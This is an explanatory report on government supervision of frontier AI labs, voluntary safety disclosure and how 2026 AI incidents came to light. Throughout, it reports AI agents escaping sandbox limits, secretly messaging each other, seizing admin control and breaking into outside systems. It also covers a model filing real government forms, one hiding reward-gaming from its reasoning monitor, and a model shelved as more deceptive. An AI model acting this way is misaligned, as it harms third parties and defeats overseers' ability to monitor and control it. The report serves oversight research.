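# Continuous government supervision of frontier AI labs compared with voluntary safety disclosure

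## What is continuous supervision, and how does it differ from what labs publish?

Continuous supervision of frontier AI labs is a proposed form of government oversight in which public officials would regularly see non-public information about a lab's models and safety work. They could ask the lab further questions and decide for themselves what to do with the answers. The idea comes largely from banking and nuclear power, which governments already supervise this way. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

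Outsiders currently rely mostly on episodic disclosure, which is information a lab releases at particular moments, typically when it launches a model or after something goes wrong. Labs release some of this information by choice, and laws in California and the European Union now require them to release some of it. But labs write down much more than they release, and what supervision would add depends on which documents exist and who can read them.

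### The documents inside a lab

The broadest document labs publish is the safety framework, a lab's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The lab's leadership approves the framework, which covers every frontier model the lab makes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds, and OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

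The lab can also rewrite the policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was doing so after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability. In the breach, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new version may well be stricter, but OpenAI does not need anyone outside the company to approve it.

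A lab writes a system card for a particular model and publishes it at launch. The card describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. "Risk report" is a looser term for a lab's account of how dangerous it judges its models to be and why it accepts that level of risk. The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the new laws, is a "Safety and Security Model Report". Regulators are the main audience for such reports, and the public sees what the lab chooses to release or the law requires to be released. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It will also revise the report if a serious incident or anything else undermines its reasons for finding the risks acceptable.

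A safety case is more demanding. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- Objectives fix what "safe enough" means. In their illustration, a risk is unacceptable if there is at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
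- Arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, for instance because it could not cause such harm even if it tried.
- Evidence, such as test results, supports each step.
- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, so a lab that later gives the model much more training may need a new case.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe. A lab can fill a system card with test results without ever arguing that they show the system is safe, but in a safety case it has to make that argument. It must also justify its own framework by explaining why a model below the chosen thresholds is safe to deploy. The developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, perhaps a board or a regulator. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses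 much the same definition. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and they acknowledge critics who think safety cases give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review.

Labs fall some way short of this standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model improves through scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI treats true safety cases as an aspiration. According to Bu (卜) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the same guidelines, a second staff member writes a dissent report looking for flaws in the argument, and several senior leaders can each veto the run. The company's internal oversight committee can read the documents,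 and auditors get enough access to check them. Government officials would see them only if OpenAI shared them or a law required it.

Outsiders rarely see the other two kinds of document. A deployment plan sets out who will use a model, when, and under which safeguards. Staff prepare it before the model is used, and the public learns of the result when a product appears. The plan may also cover internal deployment, which is the lab's own use of a model it built. Internal deployment often comes before a public release and sometimes replaces one.

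Incident records are a lab's files on incidents, in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits, and near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. At OpenAI, alerts may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then grade the event's severity, look for its root cause and work out whether any law requires the company to report it. Because the lab is the first to judge which events are reportable, officials may never hear of those it screens out.

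### What makes oversight "supervision"

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, defines supervision as a combination of information-gathering powers and discretionary authority. The powers let officials obtain non-public information without opening a formal investigation, by reviewing internal documents, observing meetings, interviewing employees at all levels and asking for more data. Discretionary authority lets officials go beyond observing and judge whether and how to intervene. They might offer informal advice, require a change in practice, delay a launch or move to enforcement. Without the information-gathering powers, they would have to base these decisions on whatever the lab chose to publish.

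US law tells the banking agencies to promote the safe and sound functioning of banks, but as Tarullo (2026) points out, Congress never specified how safe a bank should be. Eliminating all risk would drastically cut lending, so supervisors have had to accept some risk and use their discretion to decide which practices to curtail. Similarly, no legislature has settled how much risk from a frontier AI model is tolerable. Conti-Brown and Vanatta, also writing about banks, describe a shared system in which the bank keeps control of front-line risk management and the government must keep control of the risk that remains. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the lab would train its models and design its tests, while officials would probe the results and sometimes object.

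Under Wills's proposal for AI, a statute would ban developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submitted to supervision. Supervision would start with regular reports. Officials could follow up on anything that worried them and, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Without a statute, supervision would depend on the labs' consent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes starting with contracts between labs and a supervisor, but concedes that a contract binds only those who sign it. A lab facing a stop to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work elsewhere.

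*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind Wills's post, recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first condition looks the most open to dispute, because a reporting law with strong enough follow-up powers might achieve most of the objective.

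Supervision as Wills defines it could still be occasional. In an essay that builds on Wills's work, Michael Bennett adds continuousness and dedication, and calls the result "dedicated continuous supervision". Continuousness refers to how often information flows to officials, which can range from examinations only at product launches to daily reports. Dedication means that particular staff stay with one company long enough to learn its technology, habits and people.

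Continuous supervision can include stationing inspectors inside the lab, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, but physical presence is only one possible feature. Bennett therefore calls the common image of inspectors with desks in the lab somewhat misleading. To count as continuous supervisors, officials would need the right to see documents and question staff, and with those rights they could work remotely.

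Some existing arrangements come close to continuous supervision. The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models in partnership with industry, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) disclaims any attempt to mandate requirements for developers. The institute has access and expertise but lacks a supervisor's authority. Embedded assessments also come close, but private evaluators conduct them. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes independent evaluators with employee-like access to a lab's systems, staff and documents, and recommends that their work be continuous. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four pilot assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. These assessors may end up seeing more than some regulators do, but they are there because the lab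 agreed to have them, and they have no legal power to stop a launch.

### Three arrangements compared

Debates about AI oversight often conflate three arrangements that give outsiders different powers. In voluntary episodic disclosure, the lab decides what to publish and when. In mandatory episodic reporting, a law requires the lab to publish or file certain things at certain times. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that under California's SB 53, the state trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies then verify the companies' claims. Continuous supervision adds an ongoing relationship in which the supervisor has the right to ask the lab questions and to act.

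| | Voluntary episodic disclosure | Mandatory episodic reporting | Continuous supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content? | The lab | The law sets the topics and the lab fills them in | The lab sends regular reports and officials ask for more |
| When does it arrive? | At launch, or after an incident if the lab wishes | On dates or events fixed by law | On a frequent schedule, and on request |
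| Who reads it? | Anyone | Government offices, and the public in part | Officials who follow that lab, mostly in confidence |
| Can the reader ask further questions? | Yes, but the lab need not answer | Within limits set by the law | Yes, and the lab must answer |
| Can the reader act? | Only by public pressure, taking business elsewhere or going to court | Mainly by penalising breaches, though powers vary | Yes, from informal advice to delaying a launch |

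Real laws fall on a range between disclosure and supervision. A reporting law is closer to supervision when officials can demand documents more freely and do more with them.

### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a lab trains a model called Heron. Heron goes through the stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*: research, internal deployment, external deployment, and then the response to any incidents.

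In February, during reinforcement learning, a Heron agent finds a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment where it works, and tries to reach an outside server. A network rule blocks the attempt. The lab pauses training for two weeks, repairs the flaw and resumes. This is a near miss, and under voluntary disclosure outsiders hear about it only if the lab decides to tell them. Labs sometimes do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported a real two-week pause that the company itself had announced, though the Hugging Face breach had already put it under scrutiny. Mandatory reporting might not help much here. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds the current rules inadequate and recommends extending state and EU reporting duties to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal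 use. A supervisor would see the pause in the next regular report, or hear of it sooner from staff, and could ask for the logs. If the lab's answers were poor, the supervisor could insist on an outside test of the sandbox before training resumed.

By April, 400 of the lab's engineers are using Heron. In the third week it starts working around an approval step that earlier tests had not covered, so the lab withdraws access and writes new tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed, leading the company to pause access. That disclosure was useful, but it was voluntary and came afterwards. Heron's lab could choose to say nothing. Under a reporting law, officials might receive a periodic summary of risks from internal use, depending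 on the statute, and learn weeks later that the lab considers Heron's risk acceptable. Under continuous supervision, officials would have read the deployment plan before any engineer logged in, and could have asked what would make the lab withdraw access. Wills gives particular weight to internal use because officials could learn of new capabilities that are not yet known outside the lab.

The lab releases Heron in July, having decided that it falls just below the top threshold in its safety framework, and publishes a system card. Labs sometimes decide against their own interests, as when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical cybersecurity threshold, which brought stricter safeguards. But readers of Heron's system card cannot rerun the tests, and the card may cover the April episode in a single paragraph or omit it. A reporting law would set some of the card's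 contents and let officials check them against the published framework. Supervisors would see the draft safety case and any dissent report while the lab could still change its plans. They could ask for another test or delay the launch. They could also approve it wrongly, since, as *Who Can Say No?* warns, a supervisor depends on the lab both for access and for the expertise to interpret what it sees.

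In September a customer discovers that a Heron agent has copied files from another company's server. The public may learn of it from the lab, the victim or the press. A reporting law requires officials to be told only if the incident is serious enough to meet the legal definition, and according to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the definition in their state's law. Supervisors would already have the February logs and could check whether the same weakness was to blame. The public might still know nothing about February, because supervisors usually promise companies confidentiality in return for candour.

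## How much do voluntary disclosures reveal?

Voluntary disclosures reveal a fair amount about how the leading labs test the models they release, but much less about tests that went badly and models kept inside the company. Readers also cannot check whether a lab's account is complete, which limits even the studies that compare labs.

### What two transparency rankings found

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition of an index led by researchers at Stanford University, scores 13 makers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model's properties and release, and its effects on users and the economy. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, from public information.

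The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates the decline in transparency, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some of the decline looks real. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but did not do so in 2025. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. The scores are also dated, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive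 assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 among the models covered.

Many of the points concern matters such as data licences and energy use, so a low total does not mean that a lab is hiding something dangerous. Wan and colleagues' findings on evaluations bear more directly on safety. Companies tend to publish the results of their capability and risk tests, but they often give too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers cannot tell how much of a score reflects questions the model had already seen.

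The 2024 edition offers some support for giving officials a right to ask labs questions. That year the researchers requested reports from the companies instead of relying on what was already public, and the companies released new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Labs apparently keep some information private only because nobody has asked for it. But answering was voluntary, and many companies ignored the next request.

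The second ranking, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers safety more closely. Staff at the nonprofit gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators across six areas. The table shows some of these grades beside the change in each company's transparency score.

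| Company | Safety index: overall | Safety index: risk assessment | Safety index: information sharing | Transparency index: change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | −5 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− | −14 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− | −6 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | −29 |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D | New in 2025, at 26 |
| xAI | F | D− | D | New in 2025, at 14 |
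| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | New in 2025, at 32 |
| Mistral | F | F | D− | −37 |

The three leading labs did better on sharing information than on most of the safety practices they reported. The reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm, on the models under review. Almost no company had secured a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal deployment, and it said that outside testers did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

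The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that companies control what they disclose to the index, so graders struggle to distinguish a secretive company from a careless one. Graders could not verify individual claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Some of the grading also has little to do with openness. For example, one of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which a candid lab could decline to do.

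More documentation would not necessarily fix this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising reports of AI tests, warns that developers could present its completeness scores as proof that a test was rigorous, when the scores measure how well the developer has documented it. A lab can also document its compliance with a standard it has recently lowered. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the index reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

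### Late, thin and missing cards

The best-documented late model card is the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and published a six-page card three weeks later. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the delay as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. When the card came out, Fortune quoted a governance expert who called its safety information "meager" and a Google spokesperson who said any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". In August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) covered a protest letter signed by sixty British lawmakers. By then Google had published a longer report, and the company replied that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model. If so, Google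 had done the testing, but the public could not see it.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as a release. Google had called the early version a "preview" and promised a fuller report once the final version was out. The lawmakers wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it. Labs have relied on their own definitions in other cases too. OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". In March 2026 it released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, apparently the same model using less computing power per answer. OpenAI had argued in its GPT-5 card that safety results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies" for the Pro version. That is reasonable, but OpenAI had still tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology because the ordinary version was already close to a danger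 threshold. Readers of the GPT-5.4 card could not tell whether anyone had tested GPT-5.4 Pro in the same way.

xAI did not offer a definition. Nolan (2025) reported in July of that year that the company had released Grok 4 without any system card, while claiming to have run internal evaluations whose details it did not give. A card followed about six weeks after the launch.

Missing cards are more common for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 agents a survey identified as having the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluations. The researchers argue that an agent's tools, memory and planning also shape how it behaves, so a card for the underlying model cannot replace one for the agent.

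In 2026, complaints about the leading labs shifted towards what their system cards leave out. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises outside researchers' criticism of that card. They found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data and had added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. The researchers saw similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and said the problem extended across the frontier labs.

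The same cards can also contain uncomfortable admissions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI reported in its card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and the monitoring less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, saying that it relied mainly on the model's alignment and would not accept any further loss of monitorability. Critics can challenge that decision only because OpenAI disclosed it.

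### What Google volunteered, and what the press found out

Google's account of a training accident is probably the best recent case for voluntary disclosure. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and labs monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but it also learned not to mention them, and the share of shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

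No customer or journalist could have discovered this accident, because it harmed nobody outside the company and anyone reading only the model's reasoning would have concluded that its behaviour had improved. Because Google published the numbers, other labs can check their own training for the same mistake. Dragan and Popa also disclosed that Gemini 4 Argon had, in rare cases, tried to game its grading during training. Google's documentation has also grown a great deal since the six-page card. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about ten pages on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks alone. Some of that growth may reflect new legal duties.

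Still, Google picked which accident to describe and when. It presented the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, so the story supports its current policy. Outsiders also cannot tell from a single account how often such accidents happen, at Google or elsewhere.

The public learned through the Wall Street Journal in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

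OpenAI's safeguards seem to have worked here, since the company gave up a planned launch. But labs publish system cards when they launch models, so a model shelved for failing badly may never get one, and the worst alignment results are among the least likely to appear in a card. A lab can also keep using a shelved model internally, where its faults may still cause harm.

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does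 not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

This is weaker evidence than Google's account because Axios reported what employees believed and gave no test results. Staff who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. But if the report is right, the models that most concern people inside the labs have no public card. Officials with access could have asked for the containment tests and found out whether the worried employees were right.

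### Why staying silent can work

Economic models of when companies reveal bad news help explain this pattern. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that companies should end up disclosing even bad news if everyone knows they have it. Suppose each lab has tested its model and obtained a risk score between 0 (perfectly safe) and 1, with every score equally likely. Outsiders see the score only if the lab publishes it, and published scores are always true. Each lab wants to look as safe as possible.

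If every lab stayed silent, outsiders would assume an average risk of 0.5. Every lab that scored below 0.5 would then gain by publishing its score. Once those labs had published, outsiders would know that the silent ones were all above 0.5 and would assume an average of 0.75. Labs between 0.5 and 0.75 would then want to publish too. This repeats until only a lab with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

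Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when outsiders do not know whether the company has any information, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the point in 1988. A lab with a bad score can then withhold it and look like a lab that never ran the test.

Let q be the probability that a lab has a result, and let t be the risk that outsiders assume when a lab is silent. Labs with results below t publish them, and labs with results above t keep quiet. Two groups are therefore silent:

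- Labs without a result make up a share 1 − q of all labs, and their average risk is 1/2.
- Labs hiding a result make up a share q(1 − t), and their average risk is (1 + t)/2.

Outsiders cannot separate the groups, so a sensible estimate for any silent lab is the average across both:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + q(1 − t)(1 + t)/2] / [(1 − q) + q(1 − t)]

This simplifies to qt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is t = (1 − √(1 − q))/q.

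| | Half of labs have a result (q = 0.5) | Nine in ten have a result (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Labs withhold results above | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Share of results withheld | 41% | 24% |
| Average risk of labs hiding a result | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Share of silent labs that are hiding a result | 29% | 68% |

When half the labs have a test result, a lab with a risk score of 0.95 can stay silent and outsiders will estimate its risk at 0.59. They will make the same estimate for labs that never ran the test, whose average risk is only 0.5. As testing becomes more common, labs hide a smaller share of their results and outsiders become more suspicious of silence. When 90% of labs have a result, about two-thirds of the silent labs are hiding one, but outsiders cannot tell which.

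Frontier labs have ample opportunity to hide results in this way. A lab may run many tests on a model, and nobody outside the lab has the full list. Readers may be sure that a lab has tested its model for dangerous biological knowledge but not know whether it ran a particular experiment on deception. For that experiment, q may be well below 1 even at the most thorough lab.

### What checking the list of tests would change

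A lab with a bad result could not pass for an untested one if a supervisor could verify which tests each lab had run. The supervisor might do this by comparing the lab's list with its computing logs and interviewing the staff who ran the tests. In the example with q = 0.5, the supervisor would assume an average risk of 0.79 for the labs known to be hiding a result. Any of them with a score below 0.79 would then do better by revealing it. Each disclosure would raise the average for the rest and prompt more disclosures, until no lab gained by staying silent, as Grossman and Milgrom described. The supervisor would not need the power to demand the results, though in practice officials would want it.

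Letting a supervisor see which tests a lab has run does not make the lab run more of them, and it could even discourage testing. When outsiders cannot see whether a lab has run a test, the lab risks little by testing, because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Once the supervisor can see every test, a lab gains nothing on average by running another, and tests cost money. Supervisors would therefore also need the authority to require tests.

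A public register might achieve some of what continuous supervision would. Labs would record each planned test before running it, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. *Evaluation Cards* envisages links to such preregistration systems. But somebody would still have to check that the register was complete, which would probably mean looking inside the lab.

The model assumes that published results are true, but a lab could lie or count its results in a flattering way. Martino Lena gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra card. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI cautiously counted the refusal as a success, assuming that Astra could have done the task. A less cautious lab could count refusals as failures and publish a lower risk score without saying anything false. The list of tests would not reveal that choice, so supervisors would also have to read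 how the lab scored them.

Reputation pushes labs to be more open than the theoretical model predicts. Because a lab releases many AI models, admitting a bad result now may make readers trust its next model card. That could be part of the reason Google described its accident. But reputation only has this effect if a lab cares about looking bad. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any test results, even though it claimed to have tested the model and so couldn't use the usual excuse that it had no results to publish.

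Liability could encourage or discourage disclosure. Someone harmed by an AI model could use a lab's published warning against it in court, which gives the lab a reason to say nothing. They could also use evidence that the lab concealed a danger it knew about. The theoretical model also assumes that labs only want to look safe, but some dangerous results, such as a high score for finding software flaws, may attract customers as well as worry officials.

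Some results should not be public because they would help competitors or attackers. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed sending different information to different readers. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive risk assessments and reports of near misses, but only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs. Labs would also report when their safety procedures had failed or staff had not followed them, which few companies seem likely to volunteer in a system card.

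## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

The AI incidents of 2026 came to light through victims, outside researchers, journalists, a government testing body and the labs themselves, often months after they happened. Zaheed Kara lists similar routes in a brief on incident reporting that GovAI published in September. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, but Kara does not credit those laws with any of the discoveries.

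Whether supervision would have helped depends largely on whether the lab knew about the incident. An official with a standing right to read the lab's incident log could have learned of any incident that staff had noticed and recorded, but the log would not have included incidents that nobody had noticed.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had deliberately switched off some safeguards. The agents searched for the answers online instead of solving the tasks as intended, and they broke into Hugging Face because they inferred it might host the answers. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

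| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training look for ways round limits on their internet access and begin leaving one another messages on an internal service |
| Around 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
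| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a third alert and investigates |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
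| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore went public first, five days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew AI agents were responsible but not which model was behind them. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it made the connection and told Hugging Face the same day, then told the public the next day.

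The more damaging delay came before the breach. The June alert came 14 days before the break-in, and the 5 July alert came six days before it. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were messaging one another, although responders had found the messages in June.

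The public record is vaguer about when governments heard. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI, whose summary gives no date.

### Incidents that took months to surface

Another group of OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki in May and spent weeks exchanging messages on it to collaborate on a web research test. Willison (2026), a software developer who logs such cases on his blog, dates the first test edits to 11 May. Independent researchers spotted the activity in August, and Reuters first reported it on 4 September, 116 days after those edits. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had known for weeks. The company told reporters that it could not respond to findings it had not yet been able to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026).

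Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). Larsen and two colleagues soon revealed that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found unauthorised edits there too.

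Google's case is similar, except that Google gave a reason for its silence. In May, during a test conducted by the contractor Irregular, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies. Google knew by July but confirmed it only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Willison quotes the company's explanation that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

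Anthropic found its first incidents by reviewing records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs after OpenAI's announcement in July. In six of the runs, Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. These runs made up three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic explained that it had told Claude the tests were simulations without internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner. It published the findings on 30 July.

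The visa applications came from a different kind of test, in which a Claude model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how, when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and told the public on 9 October, at least 131 days after the first application and at least 39 days after the last.

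At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed problems with its own tests much more quickly. Between 25 and 28 July, agents it was testing tried to compromise real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this on 4 August, a week after the tests ended. It also worked with the software-hosting site GitHub to notify the users involved, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported. A public body with no product to sell probably finds it easier to disclose such problems. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so expert officials can evidently misjudge a test too.

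In the most recent case, the target, Epoch AI, published the report. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, during an outside alignment evaluation involving a company called Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated staff but did not access private data. Epoch's summary gives only the month of the events, so the reporting delay can't be calculated from it.

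Four of the incidents are dated precisely enough to separate how long the lab took to notice the problem from how long it then took to tell the public. The delays are given as ranges because some events are dated only to the month.

| Incident | From the event to the lab noticing | From the lab noticing to the public hearing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 8 days | 2 days |
| Claude breaks into real systems (earliest case) | At least 82 days | At most 9 days |
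| Gemini breaks into three companies | 1 to 3 months | 49 to 79 days |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 2 to 3 months | Under 3 weeks |

### What a right to read the logs would have changed

Access to incident logs could have shortened only the delays in the right-hand column. It would have made the most difference at Google. Government officials could have read about the three break-ins in July and decided for themselves whether the companies, or other labs, needed a warning. They could have done the same for the German wiki once OpenAI knew about it.

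For the Hugging Face breach, much would have depended on how often officials received the log. With weekly reports, they would have seen the June alert at least seven days before the break-in began. With monthly reports on a random date, the chance of one arriving in the 14 days between that alert and the break-in would have been a little under half. The chance of a report arriving in the six days after the second alert would have been about 86% with weekly reports and 20% with monthly ones.

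Officials would then have had to see a danger that OpenAI's own staff had missed. That seems unlikely for the June alert, which experienced responders had investigated and judged tolerable. It seems more likely for the July alert, because agents had taken administrator control of an internal system and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. A supervisor could reasonably have asked what would stop the agents from finding another way out, which they did on 8 July, and delayed the restart until there was a good answer. The supervisor would have needed the authority to delay the tests as well as access to the log.

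The May activity might not have reached an incident log, since one team saw it and the company apparently took no wider action. An official who regularly talked to research staff might have heard about it, which is an argument for assigning people to a lab as well as collecting its records.

The right to read logs would not have helped with the visa applications while Anthropic was unaware of them. An official reading raw test transcripts at random would probably have missed the break-ins. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July involved one, so a sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any.

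A supervisor might have done better by asking a well-chosen question. By 30 July, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that some of its supposedly isolated tests could reach real systems. Its review had covered cybersecurity tests, and a supervisor could have asked whether it had checked the others. A search soon afterwards might have found the May visa application and prevented some or all of the 19 that followed in August.

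Officials who supervised several labs could also have asked all of them about Irregular at once, in what is called a horizontal examination. The Record reported in August that the contractor had been involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The examination could have started on the day Anthropic published its findings, 50 days before Google's incident, which also involved Irregular, became public. Contractors may hold some of the relevant records, so a right to inspect only the labs' own files could miss cases like these and the one at Epoch.

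Better monitoring would leave fewer entries in the left-hand column. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said in October that the company had added monitoring so that staff could step in immediately when a model used the internet in ways it shouldn't. A government supervisor could check whether such monitoring worked and covered every test.
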